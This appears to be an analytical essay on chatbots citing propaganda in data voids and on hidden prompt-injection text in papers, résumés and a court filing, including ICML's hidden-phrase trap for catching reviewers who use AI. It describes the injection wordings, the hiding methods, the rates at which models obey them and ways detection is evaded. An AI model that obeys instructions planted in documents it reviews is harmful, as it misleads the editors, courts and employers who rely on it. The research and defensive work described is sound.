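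Their scoring may be too lenient. Thirty answers cited a Pravda site without endorsing the false claim. About a third of these listed the site among "conflicting reports", and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. A government accused of something may be satisfied if a chatbot tells people that reports conflict. Letoqueux thought the Israeli sites could provide this kind of "damage control". A score that records only whether the chatbot endorsed a claim would not capture this effect for either the Pravda or the Israeli sites.

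### What a data void explains

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids like the one that Germain's hot-dog page filled. A chatbot that searches for 13 laboratories in Armenia may find little except the Pravda story. The researchers contrast this with "LLM grooming", in which someone deliberately spreads false claims online so that models will absorb them. They argue that successful grooming should have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of questions, but the chatbots gave none on the three well-known claims, which mainstream news organisations had covered and debunked.

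If the data-void explanation is right, chatbots should cite Pravda less often once a respected outlet covers the same claim. They should also be about as likely to cite any other page that is the only one on its subject, regardless of who wrote it or why. The study did not test either prediction, but Germain's experiment fits the second, since his page had no government or network behind it.

But a data void and a deliberate campaign can both be part of the cause, because the campaign plants a page and the void leaves it with little competition. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target particular voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. However, Pravda publishes 3.6 million articles a year, so it can fill voids without targeting them, since some of its articles will be the only ones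 on their subject.

The data-void explanation is also weaker for the answers that supported false claims. The researchers found 21 of these, and only four used a Pravda link as support. Gemini, which never cited a Pravda site, gave 14 of the 21. It may have found the claims elsewhere, learned them in training or made them up. Alyukov and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots made the claims up, partly because several made the same errors, but they say they cannot rule it out.

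The study's 416 answers also contain less information than 416 independent answers would, because there were only 13 questions and three of the four chatbots almost always gave the same verdict when asked again. If the study had tested three other well-known claims, the zero might have been a small positive number. The result is still reasonable evidence that the network had not made these four chatbots cite it on major subjects.

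Pravda republishes other people's material, so a chatbot that repeated one of its claims in NewsGuard's test may have found it on a Russian state broadcaster's website instead. The claims contain no marker that would identify the page a chatbot read. NewsGuard also chose claims the network was known to have spread, so its 33% doesn't measure how often an ordinary user should expect propaganda in an answer. Neither does Alyukov and colleagues' 5%, since they also started from known false claims.

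Some data voids last only a few days. In June 2025, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed China sending military aid to Iran. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots about the claim six days after it first appeared online, and six repeated it as fact. The claim was too recent to be in their training data, so they had probably found it through search before enough reliable pages had corrected it. In Lawfare, NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi distinguishes cases like this, in which false stories spread into search results, from deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems, though a user who reads the wrong answer can't tell which has happened.

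### State media and the wording of the question

Chatbots may cite openly Russian outlets more often than the Pravda network. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports a test in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of the 300 answers cited a source linked to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT, but only two links in all the answers led to the Pravda network.

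The chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources 11% of the time in response to neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% for questions that demanded evidence for one. An auditor can therefore get a low or high figure from the same chatbots by changing the wording of the questions. These percentages count citations, and an answer can cite RT while disagreeing with it.

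ChatGPT cited the most Russian sources in this test, although it had cited no Pravda site in the study by Alyukov and colleagues. The results are compatible because this test counted a much wider range of sources. In three languages, ChatGPT also cited an RT article that a little-known Azerbaijani website had reposted. A chatbot that blocked RT's own address could still have retrieved that copy.

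The problem persists in newer models. According to Ynetnews' *Claude increasingly trips over Russian, Iranian propaganda, report says*, a later NewsGuard review found that Claude repeated false claims favourable to Russia in 15% of answers to prompts like those an ordinary user might write. Comparing this figure with the earlier 33% would not show whether chatbots in general have improved, because it covers only one chatbot and a different set of prompts.

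### The same standard for Israel and Russia

The Russian and Israeli projects differ in openness and accuracy. NewsGuard counted at least 207 provably false claims on the Russian Pravda network. On the Israeli side, Clock Tower X and Piro disclose their client, and the Hanover Institute relies more on selection and framing than on false claims. The difference in disclosure applies to these projects and doesn't reliably distinguish governments' methods in general. Ynet reports that in August 2026 OpenAI exposed a Russian operation that had invented a research institute supposedly based in Israel.

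The evidence that the Israeli sites are effective is weaker. Alyukov and colleagues' objections to NewsGuard's test apply more strongly to a handful of questions from a reporter, particularly if a question resembles a headline on the site. If those objections are reason to dismiss the 33%, they are also reason not to accept one answer from Perplexity as proof that Israel's campaign works. The failed searches by Axios and the Washington Examiner do not show that the campaign doesn't work, because a site could be missing from a few answers and present in many others.

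A fairer test would use the same design for both governments. Researchers would ask each chatbot neutral, narrow and leading questions many times, then repeat them with the sponsored sites removed from the search results. They would record any falsehoods the chatbot repeats, as well as changes in what it emphasises and which sources it casts doubt on. Asking about a country with no known campaign would help separate the effect of the sites from the chatbot's usual way of handling disputes.

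Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines warn users about data voids and work with news organisations to fill them. The Denver candidate did something similar when he got his race listed on Ballotpedia. This should help with obscure factual questions, but it is less likely to help with a question such as whether Israel's army is the most moral in the world. Many pages already discuss that army's conduct, but few repeat the question in their title, and a chatbot may choose one that does.

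## Hidden requests for praise in academic papers

In 2025, journalists found that academics had put text in their papers that was addressed to AI systems and invisible to human readers. Clock Tower X's websites, by contrast, carry a notice saying who paid for them. The hidden text reached the model inside a document that the user had supplied for it to judge, like the proposal that Marta Quell sends to a dairy.

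In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who list its strengths and weaknesses and recommend whether to publish it. The big machine learning conferences also ask for a score, usually out of 10. Many publishers forbid reviewers to put a manuscript into a chatbot, partly because manuscripts are confidential. But *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the journal Nature in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools in peer review. An author who expects this can leave a message for the chatbot in the manuscript.

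### The manuscripts found in 2025

In November 2024, a research scientist at the chip company Nvidia posted on X to compare ChatGPT's reviews of a paper with and without an added line telling it to write only a positive review. On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that authors had hidden similar lines in manuscripts on arXiv, a public website where researchers post papers, often before publication. *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers* (Nair, 2026) gives Nikkei's count as 17 manuscripts from 14 institutions in eight countries. Nature soon counted 18 and reported that the post on X seemed to have inspired some of the wording.

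Lin also counted 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts by searching arXiv for phrases such as "GIVE A POSITIVE REVIEW". Their authors had hidden the prompts using white text and microscopic fonts. One manuscript was about using language models to write peer reviews. Lin sorts the prompts into four types.

| Type | Manuscripts | What the hidden text asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | A favourable review, in two cases with no negatives |
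| Accept paper | 3 | A recommendation to accept, with reasons supplied |
| Combined | 2 | Both of these |
| Detailed outline | 3 | A list of strengths to stress and trivial weaknesses to mention |

Seven of the ten prompts in the first row had identical wording, as did all three in the last row. Lin thinks this repetition suggests that authors were copying one another more than planning individual deceptions.

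The count is weak evidence of how common the practice was. To influence a reviewer, an author needs the hidden text only in the version sent for review, which the public often cannot see, and can delete it before posting the paper. Lin's search could find only papers that still contained the text and used the phrases he looked for. He found no examples on four other preprint sites or in published papers, which may mean that the practice had not spread beyond computer science or that authors elsewhere had deleted the text.

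A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, told Nikkei that the hidden prompt in the team's paper was inappropriate and that the team would withdraw the paper from a conference. KAIST said it had not known about the prompts and would draw up guidelines on AI. Nature reported that Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey had ordered a paper removed from circulation while it investigated, and that Dalhousie University in Canada had asked arXiv to take one down. But a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo defended the hidden text as a counter against "lazy reviewers" who use AI.

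### The defence that the prompts were traps

The professor's argument has some force, because if a conference bans chatbots, the hidden text can affect only reviewers who break the ban. Lin describes teachers who use a similar method. They hide an instruction in an assignment to include the words "Frankenstein" and "banana", which exposes students who paste the assignment into a chatbot.

But the teachers' trick works because an honest essay would be unlikely to contain the odd words. In reply to the defence, Lin says that a real trap would be an instruction to do something neutral or obviously wrong, such as reviewing a completely different paper. All 18 manuscripts contained instructions that would help their authors.

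Praise is also a poor sign that a chatbot wrote a review, because people write favourable reviews too, and chatbots write many without any hidden text. An author who secretly asked for praise and got it would have learned almost nothing about who wrote the review, and would have had little reason to complain to the conference.

In 2025 it was technically possible to catch AI-written reviews with a hidden prompt that did not ask for praise. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) hid a request that the model mention a mathematical theorem unrelated to the paper. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, mentioned it in 35% of its reviews. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, mentioned it in 99%, but was tested on only two papers. The Transmitter reports that in 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who broke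 its rules.

The defence also assumes that using AI is against the rules, but often it isn't. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. The artificial intelligence conference AAAI now gives every paper an AI-written review alongside the human ones, so hidden text in a submission would target a system that the conference itself chose to use.

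Lin calls hiding these requests a "questionable research practice", a category less serious than fabricating data or plagiarism. He chose the term because it describes what authors did without assuming a motive. Some may have copied the text naively, while others may have calculated its effect.

### Whether a plain request for praise works

Collu and colleagues began with two papers that ICLR, another large machine learning conference, had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to review each paper five times and score it out of 10. Without hidden text, the average scores were 8.3 and 8.0. They then hid an instruction in each paper to write a positive review with no negatives. The first paper's average rose to 8.7 and the second's stayed at 8.0, but the reviews still listed weaknesses.

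When the researchers asked GPT-4o whether the paper contained a hidden instruction, it said yes, so it had read the hidden text. The instruction added so little partly because the model was already recommending papers that human reviewers had rejected. An 8 is a positive review, so following the instruction required little change.

On the same two papers, the researchers also tried all the wordings Lin had listed at the time and found no measurable effect. They concluded that the prompts in the real manuscripts had not meaningfully affected peer review. That conclusion is too broad for a test of one model and two papers, because the people who hid those prompts could not choose their reviewers' chatbots, and the same wordings did raise scores on other models.

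Other hidden text did raise GPT-4o's scores. Collu and colleagues wrote two prompts and tested them on 26 rejected papers, using four review requests that researchers had written for them. GPT-4o's average score rose from 7.93 to 9.01 with one prompt and to 9.79 with the other. On the two original papers, o3's average rose from 6.40 to 8.22 and 9.39, and the average for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) rose from 7.23 to 8.19 and 7.78. So GPT-4o's tendency to give high scores explains only part of the plain prompt's failure.

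### Larger tests on real papers

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, measured how often human and AI reviewers gave 1,000 ICLR 2024 submissions at least a "borderline accept". Human reviewers did so 43% of the time. With no added text, the rate was 54% for GPT-5 mini and 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Keuper added a line calling the paper really good and asking for high scores, both models' rates rose to 100%.

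Keuper also tried a line calling the paper really bad, and both models' acceptance rates fell to 0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94% shows that one line could determine its verdict. Its earlier rise from 94% to 100% showed this less clearly because the model was already accepting almost everything.

Some older open models hardly reacted. Llama 3.1 70B went from 14% to 17% with the praise and to 13% with the criticism, but 56% of its reviews gave scores that don't exist on ICLR's scale. Keuper suggests that models that can follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. If so, a model may resist only because it is bad at following instructions in general, including the reviewer's.

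In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested one prompt of each of Lin's types, copied from the real manuscripts, on 100 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. Human reviewers had given these papers an average score of 5.12. The researchers then had a model rewrite a prompt up to three times, using the latest review each time, to raise the score.

| Model and year of release | Average score, no hidden text | Highest average with a real prompt | Highest average with a rewritten prompt |
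|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 5.73 | 6.97 | 6.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 7.03 | 8.94 | 9.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 7.06 | 9.86 | 10.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 6.38 | 7.84 | 8.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (2025) | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.95 |

With the most effective real prompt, DeepSeek-V3 raised the scores of 96% of the papers by at least two points, but the effect varied greatly with the kind of prompt. The most common one in Lin's collection, a short instruction to write only a positive review, raised scores by 0.66 points on DeepSeek-V3, by 0.05 on GPT-5 and not at all on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Collu and colleagues' null result on GPT-4o is therefore not unusual for that prompt.

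The figures for rewritten prompts are probably too high. Zhou and colleagues averaged three reviews of each paper for the real prompts, but recorded the highest score from any round before averaging for the rewritten ones. A review that scored high by chance would therefore count even if the rewriting had no effect. An author who chose a prompt this way would then get a new review from the real reviewer, and couldn't pick the best of several. On GPT-5, rewritten prompts scored only 0.02 points above the best real one, even with this advantage.

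Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues found much smaller changes in a 2025 workshop paper, *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?* They took 400 papers, half of them accepted and half not, from OpenReview, the website where ICLR and NeurIPS publish their reviews. They added several hidden sentences to every page, urging strong acceptance. The average score GPT-4o mini gave rose by about 0.3 points, from 5.5 to 5.8 or 5.9 depending on the conference. Gemini 1.5 Flash's average rose by 0.4 to 0.45, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's did not change significantly.

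GPT-4o mini gave one paper 1 out of 10 and wrote in its review that it was penalising the paper for the hidden prompt. This happened once in 400 papers, so hiding a prompt carried little risk of a penalty from this model.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports a similarly modest gain of about 0.35 points across 1,441 papers. The reviews with and without hidden text discussed almost the same topics in almost the same proportions, so a person reading one would have had little chance of noticing that anything had influenced it.

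Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, found that ChatGPT followed hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%, across 5,600 experiments. They used NeurIPS and ICLR papers published before ChatGPT existed. The rates measure how often the chatbots followed the instructions, some of which were meant to catch AI-written reviews rather than win praise, so the 86% figure doesn't mean that 86% of papers would get a better score.

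### The same model in different tests

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 papers. They hid a short instruction to give only a positive review behind text that looked harmless on the page. For each model, they counted how many of the papers it had originally scored below 8 reached at least 8 with the hidden text. Several of the models also appear in the other studies, so readers can see how much the result depends on the test.

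| Model and date of release | Study | Without hidden text | With hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | Bonifazi and colleagues | Average 5.5 | Average 5.8 to 5.9 |
| | Li and colleagues | Papers scored below 8 | 67% reached 8 or more |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | Collu and colleagues | Average 7.2 | Average 7.8 to 8.2 |
| | Keuper | 85% accepted | 100% accepted |
| | Li and colleagues | Papers scored below 8 | 67% reached 8 or more |
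| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | Keuper | 54% accepted | 100% accepted |
| | Li and colleagues | Papers scored below 8 | 7% to 8% reached 8 or more |

GPT-5 mini followed the hidden requests almost perfectly in Keuper's test and hardly at all in Li and colleagues' test. Keuper counted a score of 6 as acceptance and Li and colleagues required an 8, but the higher threshold doesn't explain the difference, because only 10% to 20% of the scores in the second test rose at all.

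The position of the text relative to the reviewer's request probably matters more. In the main experiment, Keuper put the line at the start of the message that delivered the paper, before the paper's own text, rather than hiding it in the PDF. A model could easily take a line there for the reviewer's opinion. Ye and colleagues found that models confuse the sources of text, which would predict strong obedience to a line in that position. Keuper's 100% is better read as an upper limit than as the success rate of white text in a file.

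The instructions given to the AI reviewer are the most likely reason the two studies got different results with GPT-4o mini. Bonifazi and colleagues told the model to review rigorously, apply the conference's real acceptance rate and reject unsound papers outright, and it never gave more than 7 to a paper without hidden text. Li and colleagues asked for scores in a more ordinary way, and the model gave 8 or more to 72% of the NeurIPS papers before any attempt to influence it.

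Bonifazi and colleagues also tested reviewer prompts that told the models to recommend rejection and give a low score. GPT-4o mini's average score for the ICLR papers fell from 5.54 to 4.03, and adding the hidden praise to the same papers raised it only to 4.54. With the two Gemini models, the hidden text made no significant difference once the reviewer had asked for a rejection. Lin also reports that, in a small test of Gemini, hidden prompts had no effect when he explicitly asked for criticism.

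Telling a model to be strict is not a dependable defence. Keuper told Gemini 2.5 Pro that ICLR accepts fewer than 25% of papers, but the model still accepted 94%.

A model's leniency also limits how large an effect a test can measure. Journal Metrics describes a 2026 study in JAMA Network Open, a medical journal, in which hidden text raised commercial models' acceptance rate from 0% to between 99.2% and 100%. The hidden text asked for acceptance without revision, a verdict that models may almost never give a medical paper unprompted. If the researchers had counted any favourable recommendation, the baseline might have been much higher and the measured effect much smaller, even if the models had followed the hidden text just as often.

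Rejected papers may also be better than their rejection suggests. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that AI reviewers gave above-borderline scores to papers that ICLR had rejected, and suggests that their authors had improved them before posting the versions it used. Such revisions can't explain the high scores from GPT-4o, because Collu and colleagues chose papers whose posted version matched the one submitted to the conference.

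In Li and colleagues' results, the same hidden instruction led GPT-4o mini to raise 91.9% of its lower-scored ICLR 2023 papers to 8 or more, but only 25.8% of those from ICLR 2025. Both years used the same scoring scale, and the difference has no obvious explanation. A test on papers from a single year could have made the model look either very vulnerable or fairly resistant.

### Whether the text reaches the model

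Some programs that prepare a PDF for a language model extract all the text stored in the file, including white text on a white page. Others convert each page to an image and recognise the words visible in it, so they miss the white text.

Keuper separately tested whether hidden text reaches the model. White and tiny text reached ChatGPT, and it survived a common extraction program and one mode of Mistral's document-reading service. It was lost when that service read an image of the page and when Keuper gave the file to Google's Gemini chatbot. Collu and colleagues got a different result with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same year. Its output confirmed that a word from their hidden text appeared in the PDF, and the scores it gave rose. The results may differ because Google changed how Gemini reads files between the tests, or because the text was hidden in different ways.

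Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to resist the hidden requests in Bonifazi and colleagues' study, either because it read them and ignored them or because they never reached it. The researchers conclude that the prompts did not deceive the model, but they report no test that would distinguish these explanations, such as asking the model to repeat a harmless hidden word.

Lin recommends that submission systems extract the text from each file, run text recognition on an image of each page, and compare the results. Any words that appear only in the extracted text are suspicious. This would catch hidden text whether it is a command or an assertion. It should also catch Li and colleagues' disguised text, because the words in the file differ from those on the page.

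Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to look for hidden instructions before giving a score. It detected 99% of them, and the average score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 that the papers received without hidden text. But 17 papers scored at least 1.5 points too low, perhaps because the warning biased the model against the paper itself. Using a separate model to find and delete the hidden text before the review solved that problem and still caught 97% of the instructions. When the researchers generated hidden text designed to avoid detection, the original check caught only 24% and the average score rose to 8.11. A check that works on copied prompts may therefore work poorly against an author who expects it.

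### Newer models

The newest model in Li and colleagues' test was Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in May 2026. The hidden order raised between 63% and 71% of the model's lower-scored papers to 8 or more, about the same share as with Gemini 2.5 Flash a year earlier. With OpenAI's models, the share fell from 67% for GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, to less than 2% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, it was between 0% and 8%. The maker of a reviewer's chatbot was therefore a better guide to its resistance than its release date.

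Li and colleagues also report that hidden text softened the criticism in some reviews even where the score did not rise. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned fewer negatives in 39% of its reviews. But the researchers don't say how many reviews mentioned more, and a figure of this size would not be surprising if the number of negatives varied by chance from one attempt to the next.

None of these studies reports how the named flagship models of late 2026 behave as reviewers. The nearest evidence comes from AI agents that write software. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026) tested five recent models on 43 hidden instructions that people had planted on the code-sharing site GitHub. GPT-5.6 Terra and the three Claude 5.5 models obeyed none of them, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, obeyed 8.

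Those results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to reviewing. Each model was tested only once on each instruction, and the largest Claude model returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. A model may also be more likely to resist an instruction to do something risky with software than a request to praise a paper. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 sources, warn that fixed tests can overestimate how reliable AI reviewers are once authors can study them and adapt.

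*INFUSE* (2026), a broader October test of agents, gives some reason to expect that differences between models persist across tasks. Attacks compromised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 41.9% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 8.4%, so the two models ranked in the same order as in the reviewing test. Newer or more capable models were not always safer. Attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%.

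### From a higher score to an accepted paper

All these experiments end with the model's review, but a conference bases its decision on several reviews, and a human reviewer can change what the chatbot suggests. As Wang and colleagues point out, a higher score in an experiment doesn't show that hidden text changes a conference's decision. Nobody has shown that a conference accepted any of the 18 manuscripts because of the hidden prompt.

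As a made-up example, suppose one reviewer in five gives the whole file to a chatbot, the hidden text reaches the model in three-quarters of those cases, and it adds two points in half of the cases where it reaches the model. The average gain per review would be only 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.15 points. Most papers would gain nothing, but a few would gain two points from one reviewer, which could decide a borderline case. The average gain would grow if more reviewers relied on chatbots, even if the models were no easier to influence.

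Wang and colleagues also cite research that used repeated feedback from an AI reviewer to revise a paper towards a better score. This requires no hidden text, so comparing the file with a picture of the page would not detect it. Some of the gain may be deserved, because a rewrite can make a paper clearer. An author who wants a better score from a chatbot may therefore have a safer option than hidden prompts, one that most conferences would have trouble forbidding.

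### Job applications and a court filing

Job applicants have the same opportunity as academics, since many employers use AI to screen résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés with an automated detector and flagged 2,030, or about 1%. The rates in its two collections were 1.19% and 0.91%. Unlike Lin's count, this one includes the total number searched, so it gives an estimate of how common the practice is among applicants.

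The researchers call the figure a conservative lower bound because the detector misses some hidden prompts. But it also flags some résumés that don't contain any. In their checks, 86.1% of flagged résumés contained a hidden prompt, which would reduce the count from 2,030 to about 1,750, or 0.9%. The true rate could still be higher than 1%, depending on how many the detector missed.

This study measured how often applicants try hidden text, and other experiments have measured whether it helps them. *ResumeShield* (2026) summarises research in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when candidates were similar and few used it. The advantage collapsed when many did, as it did for Chu and Hou's skincare brands. Hidden text can also list invented qualifications instead of giving a command.

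The Connecticut litigant who hid white text in a court filing got no benefit from it. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* reports that a judge imposed sanctions on 6 August 2026. The litigant, who had no lawyer, can no longer file documents electronically and must bring them to the court on paper. The litigant kept hiding messages after the judge gave a warning, although some of the later ones were jokes. According to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*, they included a "hi :)" and a link to a Nosferatu video.

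The litigant told 404 Media that the text was an "audit" to find out whether the court was secretly using AI. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case* quotes the litigant's argument that either no AI system would read the instruction and nobody would ever discover it, or one would read it and thereby prove that the court used AI. This has the same weakness as the professor's trap, because the text asked for agreement with the filing. A ruling in the litigant's favour would look the same whether an AI system had obeyed the instruction or the filing had convinced a judge.

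The judge treated the attempt as misconduct even if no AI system ever reads the instruction, and so did not need to decide whether it could have worked. The decision compares the instruction to speaking privately to a judge about a case, because the other side can neither see the message nor answer it. The judge found no American precedent, but cited a Brazilian labour court that had punished lawyers in May 2026 for hiding similar text from human readers. The Brazilian court did use an AI tool to help manage its cases.

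Hidden text can also damage its author's credibility. When 404 Media tested the filing on ChatGPT, the chatbot described the concealed instructions as a reason to doubt the litigant's good faith. GPT-4o mini had similarly marked down the paper in which it detected a hidden prompt. The Connecticut judge used AI-assisted tools while preparing the sanctions decision and checked their work, but had read the litigant's original motion on paper, where the white text was invisible.

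## How a machine learning conference used hidden instructions to catch AI-written reviews

In 2026 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in papers to find out which reviewers gave the files to chatbots. Academics had used the same technique to request praise for their own papers, but they could only guess whether a reviewer would give the file to a chatbot. The organisers instead instructed any AI system reading a paper to include two particular phrases in its review, so a review containing both had almost certainly come, at least in part, from a chatbot.

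Each phrase was a marker, like the mention of orphanages on the moon in Kevin Roose's hidden text. Roose was checking a few chatbots' answers about himself, while ICML had 24,661 submissions and 17,886 reviewers, and any reviewer who used a chatbot chose which one to use and wrote the prompt.

### Two policies for reviewers

ICML banned reviewers from using language models in 2025. That November, the organisers surveyed past reviewers about the next conference. Only 74 people responded. About 40% of them strongly preferred a complete ban on language models and about 30% strongly preferred being allowed to use one, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (2025). Because opinion was so divided, the organisers adopted two policies.

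ICML's conservative policy prohibited reviewers from using language models at any stage of reviewing. The permissive policy let reviewers give the paper to a model to help them understand it and use a model to polish their own writing. They could not ask a model for the paper's strengths and weaknesses or have it write the review. Authors could require the conservative policy for their own paper, and 29% did.

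The ban did not apply to reviewers who strongly preferred to use a model. The review form also asked reviewers to confirm that they had followed their assigned policy, so using a model under the conservative policy meant breaking an agreement.

A complete ban is also simpler to enforce than a partial one. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that AI-text detectors can't currently distinguish reviews that a model polished from reviews it wrote well enough to enforce a policy that allows polishing. Under the conservative policy, the organisers only needed to show that a model had read the paper and added something to the review.

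### From the list to the review

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how the organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction that human readers could not see to the paper's PDF, telling a model to use both phrases. A reviewer who uploaded the PDF, asked for a review and pasted in the answer would submit the phrases too. Software searched the reviews for them, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had found the instruction and was only mentioning it.

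The method came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* by Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025). Two of them, Aounon Kumar and Himabindu Lakkaraju, were the researchers Roose had consulted. In their most successful test, they added white text at the end of a paper instructing the model to open its review with an invented citation, such as "Following Mains et al. (2015)". On average, 98.6% of the reviews by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic included it. After another model paraphrased the reviews, at least 94% of the citations remained.

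A reviewer who knew about the trick could avoid it, for instance by cutting off the last page. When the instruction was moved to the middle of the paper, GPT-4o obeyed it much less often, in 46% of cases in one small test and 21% in another. Asking the chatbot to look for hidden text helped reviewers less. GPT-4o noticed the instruction about the citation in only 19% of papers, and it sometimes obeyed a hidden instruction even after noticing it.

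Those models were old by the time of the conference. The organisers tested newer ones shortly before the submission deadline, and most followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time.

### The chance of accusing an honest reviewer

A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2), so the chance of drawing any given pair for a paper was about one in 14.4 billion.

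The chance of a false accusation is higher because an honest review will contain some phrases from the list by coincidence, and any two of them could be the pair drawn for that paper. The conference also checked tens of thousands of reviews, and a single false match would be enough to accuse someone.

Rao and colleagues measured how often such coincidences occur. They took 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, written before ChatGPT existed, and counted how many possible markers of three kinds each contained. If an organiser draws one marker at random for each review, the expected number of false matches is the average number of possible markers per review, times the number of reviews, divided by the number of markers on the list.

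| Kind of marker | Length of list | Reviews containing at least one | Average per review | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare technical term | 1,000 | 99.8% | 4.564 | 46 |
| Opening phrase | 1,200 | 1.2% | 0.012 | 0.1 |
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 2.6% | 0.032 | 0.003 |

The technical terms were the least common keywords in a set of conference papers, yet almost every reviewer used at least one. Relying on a single technical term would have falsely accused about 46 people. Citations were much safer because the list was long and people seldom used any of the citations on it.

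ICML required two phrases to match. If an honest review contains m phrases from the list, it contains m(m − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, and the chance that one of them is the pair drawn for that paper is:

m(m − 1) ÷ (170,000 × 169,999)

If every honest review contained eight phrases from the list, each review would have about a one in 516 million chance of a false match. The conservative policy covered about 53,000 reviews, so the chance of at least one false match among them would be about one in 10,000. With 20 phrases in every review, that chance would rise to about one in 1,400. If ICML had drawn only one phrase for each paper, eight phrases per review would have led to two or three false accusations (53,000 × 8 ÷ 170,000 = 2.5).

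The number eight is an assumption, but the result is close to ICML's own figure. Agarwal and colleagues calculated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the conservative policy, a probability known as the family-wise error rate.

These calculations hold only because the organisers drew the phrases at random. If they had chosen expressions that chatbots overuse, a reviewer who naturally writes like a chatbot would have matched them repeatedly. If they had chosen phrases that suited each paper's subject, honest reviewers would have been more likely to use them.

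### Who was caught

The search flagged 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. The organisers removed those reviews. Fifty-one of the reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged, so the organisers deleted their remaining reviews too and dropped these reviewers from the reviewing pool.

Each paper submitted to ICML must have one author nominated as a reviewer, known as a reciprocal reviewer. Of the 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and the conference rejected the 497 papers they had submitted, about 2% of all submissions. Agarwal and colleagues at first described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, but corrected this on 26 March. The rejections also penalised co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague was writing reviews.

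The chance of even one coincidental match was about one in 10,000, so coincidence can't explain 795. But a match doesn't prove that a model wrote the whole review, and the organisers said they were not judging the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions.

Many more reviewers probably broke the ban than were caught. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed conference participants, excluding reviewers who had already been caught. Of the respondents who had reviewed under the conservative policy, 22.5% admitted using a model. The researchers also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, an AI-text detector. It classified only 52% of the reviews on conservative-policy papers as written by humans, compared with 37% on permissive-policy papers.

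The hidden phrases appeared in only 1.5% of reviews under the conservative policy. This figure is much lower partly because the trap could catch only some kinds of use. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem or correct grammar broke the rule, but the phrases were unlikely to end up in the review. The trap was also public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period, so it mostly caught careless reviewers. Detectors also make mistakes, and the people who answered the survey may not have been typical.

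### Adding a phrase and raising a score

Torrielli and colleagues had found that chatbots usually followed hidden instructions in papers, but under conditions the researchers controlled. At ICML, some reviewers gave whole files to models they chose themselves. The hidden text survived extraction from the PDF, the models followed it, and the reviewers submitted the resulting reviews with both phrases still in them. This is strong evidence that hidden text in a document can influence a model in real use.

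The same search flagged about 2.9% of the 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy. ICML took no action on those because uploading a paper could be within the rules. Kim and colleagues say the organisers marked only the PDFs reviewed under the conservative policy, but Agarwal and colleagues say they marked every paper. The matches under the permissive policy fit Agarwal and colleagues' account better.

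Nobody can calculate a success rate from these numbers, because nobody knows how many reviewers uploaded a file and got back a review without the phrases.

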